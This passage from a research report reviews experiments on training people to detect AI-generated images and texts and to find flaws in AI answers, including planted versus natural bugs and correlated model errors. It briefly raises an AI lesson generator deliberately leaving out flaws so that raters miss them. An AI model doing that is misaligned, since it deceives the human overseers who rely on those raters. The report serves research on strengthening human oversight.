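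Their accuracy on real images was 80%, compared with 84% without a lesson. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not increase suspicion of real images, but their statistical test could not rule out a meaningful decline in accuracy. Calculated from the averages, d′ was about 1.49 with the lesson and 1.28 without it, and c was about 0.09 with the lesson and 0.35 without it, so the trained group was both more sensitive and more suspicious. Two weeks later, none of the lessons had a statistically significant benefit.

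### Feedback on pairs of texts

Early attempts to train people to recognise AI-generated text had little success. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which people could not reliably tell human-written news articles, recipes and stories from those written by the language models of the time. Clark and colleagues tried three brief kinds of training: instructions about which cues to use, labelled examples with explanations, and a labelled pair to compare, also with explanations. Scores rose a little after each, but the effect was statistically significant only for the examples, not for the pair, which most resembles the method proposed for raters.

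Milička and colleagues gave people more practice but no explanations. They took passages from a varied collection of Czech writing and had the model GPT-4o continue them in the same style. Each pair contained the model's continuation and the human author's, both about 100 words long. The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, each judged 17 pairs, picking the text they thought was human and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. A random half learned the answer after every pair, and the rest got their results only at the end.

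People who received immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not and 50% expected from guessing. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next with feedback but did not rise without it, so just seeing the texts was not enough to improve performance. People who often used AI did no better than those who rarely did.

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy, although both groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they were, and at the highest confidence level their accuracy was below chance. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, but the overall link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant.

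Participants initially expected AI writing to be stiff, formal and tightly connected, which misled them whenever a human had written that way. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text, but they found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened but did not eliminate these mistaken beliefs. Similar feedback might help raters who assume that readable answers are correct, but only if the examples are labelled by correctness instead of by author.

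The two texts in each pair continued the same passage but differed in almost every sentence, so they were much less alike than near misses and gave learners many possible cues. Some cues may have been peculiar to the set-up. The researchers used a setting that makes the model choose its most likely next word, which can make writing repetitive. In one example, sentence after sentence began with "I love". People who learned to notice such repetition could struggle to recognise text from the same model on its ordinary settings.

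### How the trials compare

| Trial | Contrast in training | Feedback in training | Comparison group | Test after a delay | Transfer to other AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawel and colleagues | About 100 labelled AI and human faces | Labels supplied | People who took the test twice | None | Untested |
| DISCERN-AI, University of Southampton | AI and human faces, interleaved in the original plan | Answer after each guess, in the original plan | People who did another task | Above chance after 20 days | Untested |
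| Gray and colleagues | Six AI faces with errors, then ten practice faces | On the practice faces | Untrained people, recruited separately | None | Untested |
| Rehman and colleagues | AI faces with errors marked | None | Random group with a coffee break | None | Two models tested, with a clear gain on one |
| Geissler and colleagues, best lesson | Five AI images with errors explained | None | Random group with no lesson | No significant benefit after two weeks | Several models tested together |
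| Kamali and colleagues | 50 AI images and seven real ones | Practice questions during the talk | No untrained group | None | Same models in training and test |
| Milička and colleagues | Matched AI and human texts | After every pair | Random group without feedback | None | Untested |

Feedback alone gave mixed results. It helped Milička and colleagues' participants, who judged texts in pairs, but had no effect in another of Geissler and colleagues' lessons, which showed ten images one at a time without explanations. The contrast within pairs could explain the difference, but so could Milička and colleagues' larger number of examples or their use of texts rather than images. Milička and colleagues also measured accuracy during practice, always on pairs, and did not test whether people could later judge a single text.

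The results of the two delayed tests also conflict. DISCERN-AI corrected beliefs that had made people perform worse than chance, and a corrected belief may be easier to retain than a list of errors to look for. But the faces in the DISCERN-AI experiments all came from StyleGAN2, an older model, whereas Geissler and colleagues tested a wide range of scenes from several models. The lasting benefit may depend on how uniform the faces were.

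Rehman and colleagues came closest to testing transfer between models. The share of StyleGAN2 faces that people correctly identified as AI-generated rose from 25% to 63%. For faces from a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing random noise, the share rose only from 89% to 95%, with little room to improve. Each half of the test had only four faces from each model. The lesson also covered errors from both types of model, so the study could not measure transfer. To do that, researchers would have to train people on one model's outputs and test them on outputs from a model left out of the lesson.

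## Experiments in teaching people where language models fail

A language model may be good at history and poor at probability. Someone who knows this can decide, before reading an answer, how closely to check it. In several experiments, researchers have tried to teach people a model's failure patterns, the kinds of question it often gets wrong. These experiments are the closest evidence on the proposal to train raters, because participants study an AI system's mistakes and then work with that system or judge when to use it.

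Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe the method in four stages. Researchers choose a model and a set of questions with known answers, and separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Software then looks for groups of questions on which errors are common and describes each group in plain language, for example "linear equations in one variable". Each description becomes advice, such as not to use the model for those equations, and people practise applying it. Finally, the researchers test whether the lessons helped.

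### Lessons from chosen examples

An early version of the method left people to work out the descriptions for themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people decide whether to trust an AI on a new question by recalling similar questions they have seen. Their program built a lesson of nine questions, repeatedly adding the one that would most reduce such a learner's mistakes. People answered each question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two related questions, one on which they should rely on the AI and one on which they shouldn't, and wrote down a rule. The lesson contrasted kinds of question rather than sound and flawed answers.

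The questions were about passages from Wikipedia. A real model's errors formed only a few small groups, so the researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. The correct lesson was then a simple one, such as "the AI is bad at soccer".

In the test, 50 people who had taken these lessons worked through 15 new questions, eight of which the AI got wrong. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 people had no lessons but could see the AI's answers. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one.

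| | Lessons | No lessons, but AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The lessons seem to have helped people choose which questions to answer themselves, but not which to hand over to the AI. Seeing the AI's answers gave the second group an advantage, which confounds the comparison.

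Only 25 of the 50 people wrote down the correct lessons. They scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others, though they may simply have been more able or more careful. Their notes stayed on the screen during the test, and if they had followed them, they would have handed the AI mostly questions it got right. Yet they scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over, so knowing a failure pattern didn't ensure that people acted on it.

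### Rules in plain language

Many people had failed to find the patterns, so the next version used software to write them out. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how untrained people used an AI. Their program then looked for groups of examples on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group.

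The program improved each description using contrasting examples. One group consisted of pictures of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. The program found a picture of a busy city street at night that matched the description too well, though it was outside the group, and a picture inside the group that matched it poorly. The language model revised its description using these examples, and after another round it specified an "uncongested highway".

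The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone, including people who had no lessons, read a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

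| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain, and people also decided faster. The lessons made no difference with GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap of about 20 points between GPT-3.5's accuracy on the MMLU questions and that of people working alone. They also point to the one-sentence explanation that GPT-3.5 gave with each answer. Some of these explanations expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

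### Why the lessons failed with a language model

Stringham and colleagues considered three other explanations for the result with GPT-3.5. The first was that its errors might be too scattered to teach. They tested this with two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. Of the 100 questions about probability, it gets 40 wrong and 60 right. The coverage of "probability" is 40/50, or 80%, and its error ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67. A lesson about probability would be worth teaching because the topic accounts for most of the errors and the model often gets such questions wrong. "Questions that need reasoning" might have even higher coverage, but it would include so many correct answers that a lesson about it would be useless.

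The researchers grouped questions by existing human labels, such as the school subject or the skill a problem requires. They counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
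| School mathematics problems | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| School mathematics problems | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

Teachable patterns therefore existed for GPT-3.5, including in the MMLU questions. But the last two rows are discouraging for anyone who wants to teach the weaknesses of better models. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two, had only one such group, and a person who learned it perfectly would have no warning of almost 89% of its errors. Other ways of grouping the questions might reveal more patterns. The researchers also left out one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, although it would have been an obvious one to teach.

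The second explanation was that the software might describe the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues checked whether four methods could recover the groups they had found, and had a language model rate each match from 1 to 5. The 2023 method scored between 2.4 and 3.1 across seven combinations of model and questions. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A score of 3 often meant that a description left out something important. One method, for example, produced "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms" for virology, which would make people distrust the model on most of biology.

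Poor descriptions may therefore have weakened the 2023 lessons, though the ratings don't show by how much. The ratings also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, not how many false ones it added.

### Measuring predictions instead of team accuracy

The third explanation was that the lessons worked but the test didn't detect their effect. The 2023 study measured the accuracy of the person and the AI together. Someone may correctly expect GPT-3.5 to fail on an abstract algebra question but not know the answer themselves. Whether they guess or accept the AI's answer, team accuracy won't reflect what they have learned. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether people can predict when the model is likely to be wrong.

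Researchers tested 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after online workers in a pilot gave careless or confused answers. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large compared with how much people varied (a standardised effect of 0.88).

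No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the same questions again. The results for individual subjects also raise doubt.

| Questions | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Outside every taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
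| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The researchers added five questions that fitted none of the taught patterns, to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely. The expected answer seems to have been "uncertain", but people had to see the lessons before they could know that none applied. If these made up five of the 20 questions, a rise from 0% to 63% on them would add about 16 points to the average score. The average rose by 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for those with one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning when the lessons apply, rather than from getting better at predicting the model's errors.

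The lessons made people worse at predicting GPT-3.5's failures on moral scenarios. People had read in the descriptions that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have assumed that this included moral dilemmas. They predicted failure on 16 of these questions before the lessons but on only three afterwards, although GPT-3.5 was likely to fail on them.

Measuring predictions is still worthwhile, because a rater who expects an error but can't check the answer can ask an expert, and team accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. But the study didn't measure both predictions and team accuracy in the same people, so it can't show that the 2023 participants had learned something their scores didn't reflect. Predictions are also useful only if people act on them, and many participants in the 2021 experiment didn't.

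### Predicting an error and finding it

Predicting from a question that a model is likely to err is a different skill from finding the error in a given answer. Suppose a rater has learned that a model often gets probability wrong. Someone asks it this question: a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and a person draws two without putting the first back, so how likely are they to be the same colour? Here are two possible answers:

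> The chance of two reds is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, and the chance of two blues is 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25. The chance of a match is 13/25.

> The chance of two reds is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20, and the chance of two blues is 2/5 × 1/4 = 2/20. The chance of a match is 8/20, or 2/5.

The rater's lesson is about the question, which is the same for both answers, so it gives equal reason to distrust them. To see that the first answer is wrong, the rater has to notice that only four balls remain for the second draw, and a rater who notices this doesn't need to know anything about the model's record.

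A rater can easily score well on a test of fault-finding just by knowing where the model tends to fail. The model described earlier got 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 of the 100 on probability. A rater who flags every probability answer without reading it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 sound answers, about 6%. This rater's d′ is about 2.4, far above the 1.68 of the "more sensitive" rater in the earlier example, who caught the same share of errors. Yet this rater can't tell a sound probability answer from a flawed one. A test of fault-finding therefore needs both sound and flawed answers to the same kinds of question. Contrasting pairs supply these if each rater sees only one answer from each pair.

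Predicting where a model fails can still save work. An expert who checks only the 100 probability answers reviews a tenth of the total but covers four-fifths of the errors. Knowing that the model is weak at probability stops being useful once a new version improves, whereas a rater who knows to check how many balls are left can do so with any model's answers.

### Trials of training people to find faults

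Programming teachers have begun to use AI-made errors as exercises. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words and a language model wrote it. Whenever the program passed hidden tests, the software prompted the model to insert a bug, then checked that the new version still ran but failed a test. One bug made a program count every negative number twice. Students whose first program contained an inserted bug fixed it 92% of the time when they chose to edit the code directly.

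These students repaired programs that had already failed tests, which is easier than judging whether a program is faulty. The study also didn't compare them with students who had practised in another way. Each time, the software had a contrasting pair, a working program and a faulty near miss, but showed students only the faulty one. A trial of the proposal could show both programs to some students and only the faulty one to others, then ask everyone to judge new programs, some working and some faulty, without test results.

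Language models can already write training exercises. In *BugSpotter* (2024), students solved debugging exercises written by language models almost as often as those written by an instructor. This suggests the exercises were similarly difficult, but students may not learn as much from the generated ones.

*Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) compared students who had practised on worked examples containing errors with a control group. On six new problems, these students scored higher than the control group and worked faster, averaging 8.4 minutes compared with 11.7. But a group that practised on guided examples also beat the control group, so the errors may not explain the improvement. The test also measured how well students solved problems themselves, not whether they could find faults in an AI's solutions.

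A school study came closer to measuring judgement of AI answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in evaluating answers. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others from the same school used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop hadn't covered. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

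Pupils who had attended the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. When they had used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. But the researchers didn't keep the conversations. They judged the pupils' accuracy by whether the suggested question was complete. A separate check had shown that incomplete questions usually produced poor answers. A pupil could therefore do well by noticing that the question was inadequate, which is closer to predicting an error than to finding one. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may also have differed beforehand.

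Other short courses have helped less. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a brief lesson on AI didn't reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught 32 adults to guard against a chatbot's tendency to agree with them, and gave 28 others general advice on writing prompts. Both groups then used a chatbot to help them rank items by their usefulness for survival. The first group's training made the chatbot less likely to put items in exactly the same wrong positions as the person had. But it didn't reduce the share of mistakes that carried over into the chatbot's advice, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

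Simple warnings may make people more suspicious without making them better at finding errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of people who hadn't been warned. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the warned group found more errors. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* counted how many of 12 planted faults 639 participants found in AI-assisted writing. The faults included invented citations and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Participants found 54% of them on average, and the best of the four groups found 61%.

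No known trial from 2026 has trained people to find AI errors in medical answers or mathematics and compared them with an untrained group on new items. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge ten GPT-3.5 answers to clinical cases, five of them wrong, and to say which earlier training had helped. Such a survey can help in choosing what to teach but can't establish whether the course would work. No known trial in medicine, mathematics or programming has trained people on contrasting pairs of sound and flawed AI answers and then tested whether they could find the faults in new ones.

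## Whether manufactured flaws resemble real ones

A trial of this training would need many AI answers with known flaws. Natural flaws don't come labeled, so the easiest way to get a known flaw is to introduce one into a correct answer. Whether raters trained on these flaws would also catch natural ones depends partly on how similar the two kinds are.

### Building a pair

The procedure is much the same for text and code:

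1. Start with an output that tests or experts have confirmed to be right.
2. Change one thing that should make it wrong.
3. Confirm with a test or an expert that the new version is wrong.
4. Check the original again, especially if anyone has reworded it.
5. Match the two versions in length, tone and layout.

Suppose a health service asks an AI system how long the average patient waited last month. The system answers:

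> The north clinic saw 300 patients, who waited 10 minutes on average. The south clinic saw 100 patients, who waited 30 minutes on average. Across both clinics, patients therefore waited 15 minutes on average.

This is right. The patients at each clinic waited 3,000 minutes in total, and 6,000 minutes shared among 400 patients is 15 minutes each. A generator that has to make the answer wrong might replace the last sentence with this one:

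> To keep things simple, we can just take the midpoint of the two clinics' averages, so the average patient waited about 20 minutes.

The new answer is wrong because it weights the clinics equally, although one saw three times as many patients. The edit passes the third step but fails the fifth. The new sentence is longer and chattier, and it spells out the shortcut. A learner could pick out the flawed version without checking the numbers, and after fifty such pairs might have learned only to distrust the phrase "to keep things simple".

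A better edit changes only the figure:

> The average patient therefore waited 20 minutes.

Now the learner has to do the sum. But learners can still pick up cues over many pairs. If the flawed version always reports the longer wait, they will start choosing whichever version has worse news, so the generator should also produce pairs in which the error makes the wait look shorter. An easy test for leftover cues is to delete the first two sentences from both versions and ask people which is flawed. Without the numbers in those sentences, they should do no better than guessing.

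Generators often leave traces like the one in the failed attempt. When *Synthetic Students* (2024) had GPT-4 imitate the bugs that computing students make, the model often added a comment describing the bug. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that when they asked models for realistic errors, the output often acknowledged the error or contained an implausible one. Newer models may be better at this, but that would need to be tested.

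McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to tell programs with inserted bugs from programs without them, to check whether the insertion left traces. Small models had difficulty with this, which is reassuring because a small model might detect a stylistic pattern even if it couldn't follow the program's logic. Larger models did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs themselves rather than traces of their insertion.

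Many candidates fail the other checks. Pădurean and colleagues, whose software put bugs into programs for students to repair, had a model write five faulty versions of each correct program. About one time in seven, none of the five both compiled and failed a test, so the student received the correct program. *FormalRx* (2026) started with 17,000 correct translations of mathematical statements into a formal language. A model altered these to produce about 70,000 faulty versions, of which 56,000 still compiled. A second model checked what kind of error each of those contained and rejected about 6%, leaving 52,521. The low rejection rate could mean that the labels were good or that both models made the same mistakes.

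### What gives a planted bomb away

The stored images of threats that airports project onto X-rays of real bags can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners objected to where the threat was, but seldom to its colour, size or sharpness. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at an angle among neatly packed things. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

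Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic in some way when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it projected one into a bag. Cluttered bags also produced more realistic images, since an X-ray of a full bag rarely shows which items lie on top of others.

An error planted in an AI output can be out of place in the same way. Each line of a program may look normal, yet a model that wrote the first twenty lines carefully would not have forgotten to set the counter to zero in the next. Full bags hide planted items better, and longer, more complicated outputs might do the same for planted errors. People who know the overseen model's usual mistakes could rate how realistic the planted ones are, but like the screeners, they could report only the oddities they consciously noticed.

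### Inserted bugs compared with natural ones

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out problems in code. They paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs that raters had noticed in ChatGPT's code during ordinary work.

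The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so this doesn't show that natural bugs are easy to catch. The set left out the natural flaws that raters miss, which a course would most need to cover.

CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs, the kind it had trained on, than on natural ones. Programmers preferred its comments to a person's more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, compared with 63% on code with natural bugs. One version of the model learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Raters could likewise stop looking for flaws that never appear in their lessons.

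Inserted bugs were still useful for training. In tests scored by GPT-4, models trained only on comments about unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect this was because people agree more about which comment is best when they know what bug the code contains. That benefit may justify using somewhat less realistic bugs.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same programming tasks for every kind of bug. The table shows how often three AI models repaired the faulty programs without seeing any test results.

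| Source of the bug | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People broke a correct program | 67.7% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| People edited a model's faulty program | 36.2% | 37.8% | 39.4% |
| A small model's natural error (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| A stronger model's natural error (gpt-oss-20b) | 17.3% | 15.0% | 13.4% |

The difference is large, but it is in repairing bugs, and a bug that is hard to repair isn't always hard to notice. When someone adds a bug to a correct program, the rest of the code still shows what the program should do. But a model that misreads the task may build the whole program on that misreading, so that no single line looks out of place.

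Students who repaired AI-written code showed a similar pattern. When the first bug they met was an inserted one, their next attempt succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when it was natural. Those who edited the code typically changed 4 characters to deal with an inserted bug and 24 for a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues warn against concluding from this that inserted bugs are easier. The software inserted a bug only after a student's instructions had produced a correct program, so those students may have understood the task better.

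Models can also make realistic bugs by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add features to existing software and collected the bugs that resulted. These bugs were more varied than the ones Claude was told to introduce, and harder for three models to fix.

Contrasting pairs work best when the two examples differ only slightly, but many natural errors affect the whole answer. One way around this is to keep the answer and change the request. For example, "The average patient therefore waited 15 minutes" is a sound reply to the health service's question, but it would be a misreading if a manager had asked for the average of the two clinics' waiting times. Because the answer is the same in both cases, learners can't find the flaw by spotting a clumsy edit and have to check the answer against what each person wanted.

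### Models that learned to catch planted mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested whether practice on planted errors transfers to natural ones, using small language models as learners. The models solved four-digit multiplications and tiny Sudoku puzzles step by step. The researchers inserted wrong steps into some worked solutions, followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step, and trained the models to produce those words and the correction. They then gave the models unfinished solutions ending in either a planted error or a natural one, made by the same models after training only on correct solutions.

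On multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, another model, Qwen2.5, recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors.

The planted errors did cover the natural types. For 100 of Gemma's natural multiplication mistakes, the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in the solution, and these included the exact mistake in 99 cases. They conclude that context matters. Unlike planted errors, which can occur anywhere, natural errors occur where the model is prone to go wrong, and whatever caused them may also keep the model from noticing them.

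That explanation is one reason the result is only suggestive for people. Raters judge a model's work, not their own, so they may not share the weakness that produced an error. The learners were also very small models that imitated a fixed phrase and received no explanation of what was wrong. A person who learns why two clinics shouldn't count equally can apply the reason to cases that look different. The researchers also didn't count how often the models announced mistakes that weren't there, so we can't tell from the figures whether the models detected mistakes better or just announced them more often.

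The experiment shows that a complete list of error types may not be enough. No known experiment has trained people on planted flaws in AI outputs and then compared how well they caught planted flaws and natural ones.

### FindTheFlaws

Researchers who want to run that experiment can start with *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which contains five sets of long answers with expert notes on what is wrong with them.

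| Set | Size | Where the errors came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 319 questions | GPT-4's own answers | Two clinicians |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban) | 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arguing for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | 95 questions | GPT-4 altered correct solutions | The researchers |
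| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them | Specialists, mostly with doctorates |
| Python650 (programming) | 648 problems | GPT-4 put bugs into about half of the programs | Tests and two programmers |

Only the medical errors are fully natural. In CELS, nobody told the models to plant errors, but they had to defend a wrong answer in half of their arguments, which almost guarantees some errors.

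Good labels take a lot of work. On 97 of the medical questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. The reviewers of the surgical arguments disagreed about a fifth of the sentences. For the science questions, experts changed 165 of 198 flawed drafts, aiming for errors that would fool a non-expert with access to the web. They also revised 45 of the sound solutions, even though GPT-4 had based those on an expert's explanation. In four of the altered TheoremQA solutions, the planted error still led to the right answer.

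GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA have a sound and a flawed solution to each question, so they come closest to ready-made contrasting pairs. Many of these pairs would need editing, because a flawed GPQA solution supports a different answer from the sound one and may differ from it in several steps. Python650 has one program per problem, so it suits a test of single outputs.

The medical set would make a demanding final test, because one clinician, whose judgements served as a benchmark, accepted 92% of the sound answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. However, all the AI errors in the collection come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and raters now check much newer models that may make different kinds of errors.

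### Flaws the generator doesn't recognise

A generator that always treats the midpoint of two averages as the overall average can't plant that mistake on purpose. It would label the flawed waiting-time report correct, and might label the correct one flawed, which would teach raters the error. If the model they oversee has the same misconception, raters will be unprepared for it. A generator could also deliberately leave out a flaw.

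Different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

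*PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs into 33 types and found that different AI coding agents reported a similar mix, which differed from the mix that human maintainers had fixed. The agents tended to find logical errors that made results subtly wrong, while the maintainers more often fixed visible failures and programs that didn't behave as described. Using several AI generators might therefore add less variety to raters' training examples than one would expect.

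Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. This would let a bad label through if one model made a pair and another checked it. The rate depends on the share of false claims that each model accepts, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

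Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team that wants a second model to check its training pairs should therefore measure that model's accuracy on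 the subject, and not just choose one from another company.

Pairs also make it possible to catch some of a checker's mistakes without an answer key. The researchers asked models about claims and their opposites, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Similarly, a checker that approves both the 15-minute and the 20-minute report has made a mistake. But a checker that gets the pair backwards doesn't contradict itself, so this method would miss the labels that would harm raters most.

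### Other sources of flaws

One remedy is to collect natural errors that people find later. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer again with its comments, 24% of the answers had a flaw that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without the comments, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. A course needs flaws like these, which a model made unprompted and a rater missed. In software, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the AI-written changes that introduced them. The repaired program could serve as the correct example in a pair. But collecting errors this way takes time, the model may have changed by then, and the lessons will omit any flaw that nobody finds.

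Where good tests exist, they offer a faster way to find real flaws. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt hard programming problems many times and kept one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Nobody had to recognise the error beforehand, so this method avoids the generator's blind spots for errors the tests can catch. Programmers who had to pick the correct program without running it did worse as the problems got harder. However, the two programs may differ throughout, so these pairs are better for testing raters than for showing them what to look for.

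Experts can write flaws that no model recognises, but they are expensive, and their mistakes differ from a model's. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) lists errors such as calls to functions that don't exist and conditions nobody asked for, and notes that some of these types should be rare in code that people write. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, AI models most easily repaired the bugs that people had put into correct programs.

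Using generators from several model families is easy. *FRED* (2025) had two OpenAI models and one Google model insert errors into financial texts so that no single model's habits would dominate, though it still calls systematic errors "inevitable". Mixing generators may add variety in style and error type, but Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest it would do little about blind spots the models share.

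A small collection of real errors can make generated errors more realistic. In *Synthetic Students*, 68.8% of GPT-4's bugs were of types that real students had not made, but this fell to 6.4% when the prompt listed the types students had made. Choi and colleagues trained a model to create and fix bugs, rewarding it for bugs that were hard but fixable. Over time its bugs became less realistic, and it got worse at repairing bugs that people had written. They then rewarded it for bugs that resembled a set of real and human-written examples, and added some of those examples to its training. The share of bugs it repaired rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 examples helped.

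A team training raters could collect natural errors from the model the raters will oversee, use some to guide the generator, and keep the rest for the final test. If raters did well on new planted flaws but poorly on the natural ones, the team would know that the raters had learned to recognize patterns specific to the generator.

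## What can go wrong when an AI chooses the lessons

Even if every pair in a course is realistic and correctly labelled, the choice of pairs can mislead raters. Suppose an AI system that writes research summaries sometimes invents citations and sometimes gets its arithmetic wrong. If the generator writes lessons only about invented citations, raters may conclude that they don't need to check the arithmetic.

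### What learners infer from a teacher's choices

People draw stronger conclusions from examples when they think somebody picked them to teach. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes this with two linked equations, where *d* stands for the examples, *h* stands for a hypothesis, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

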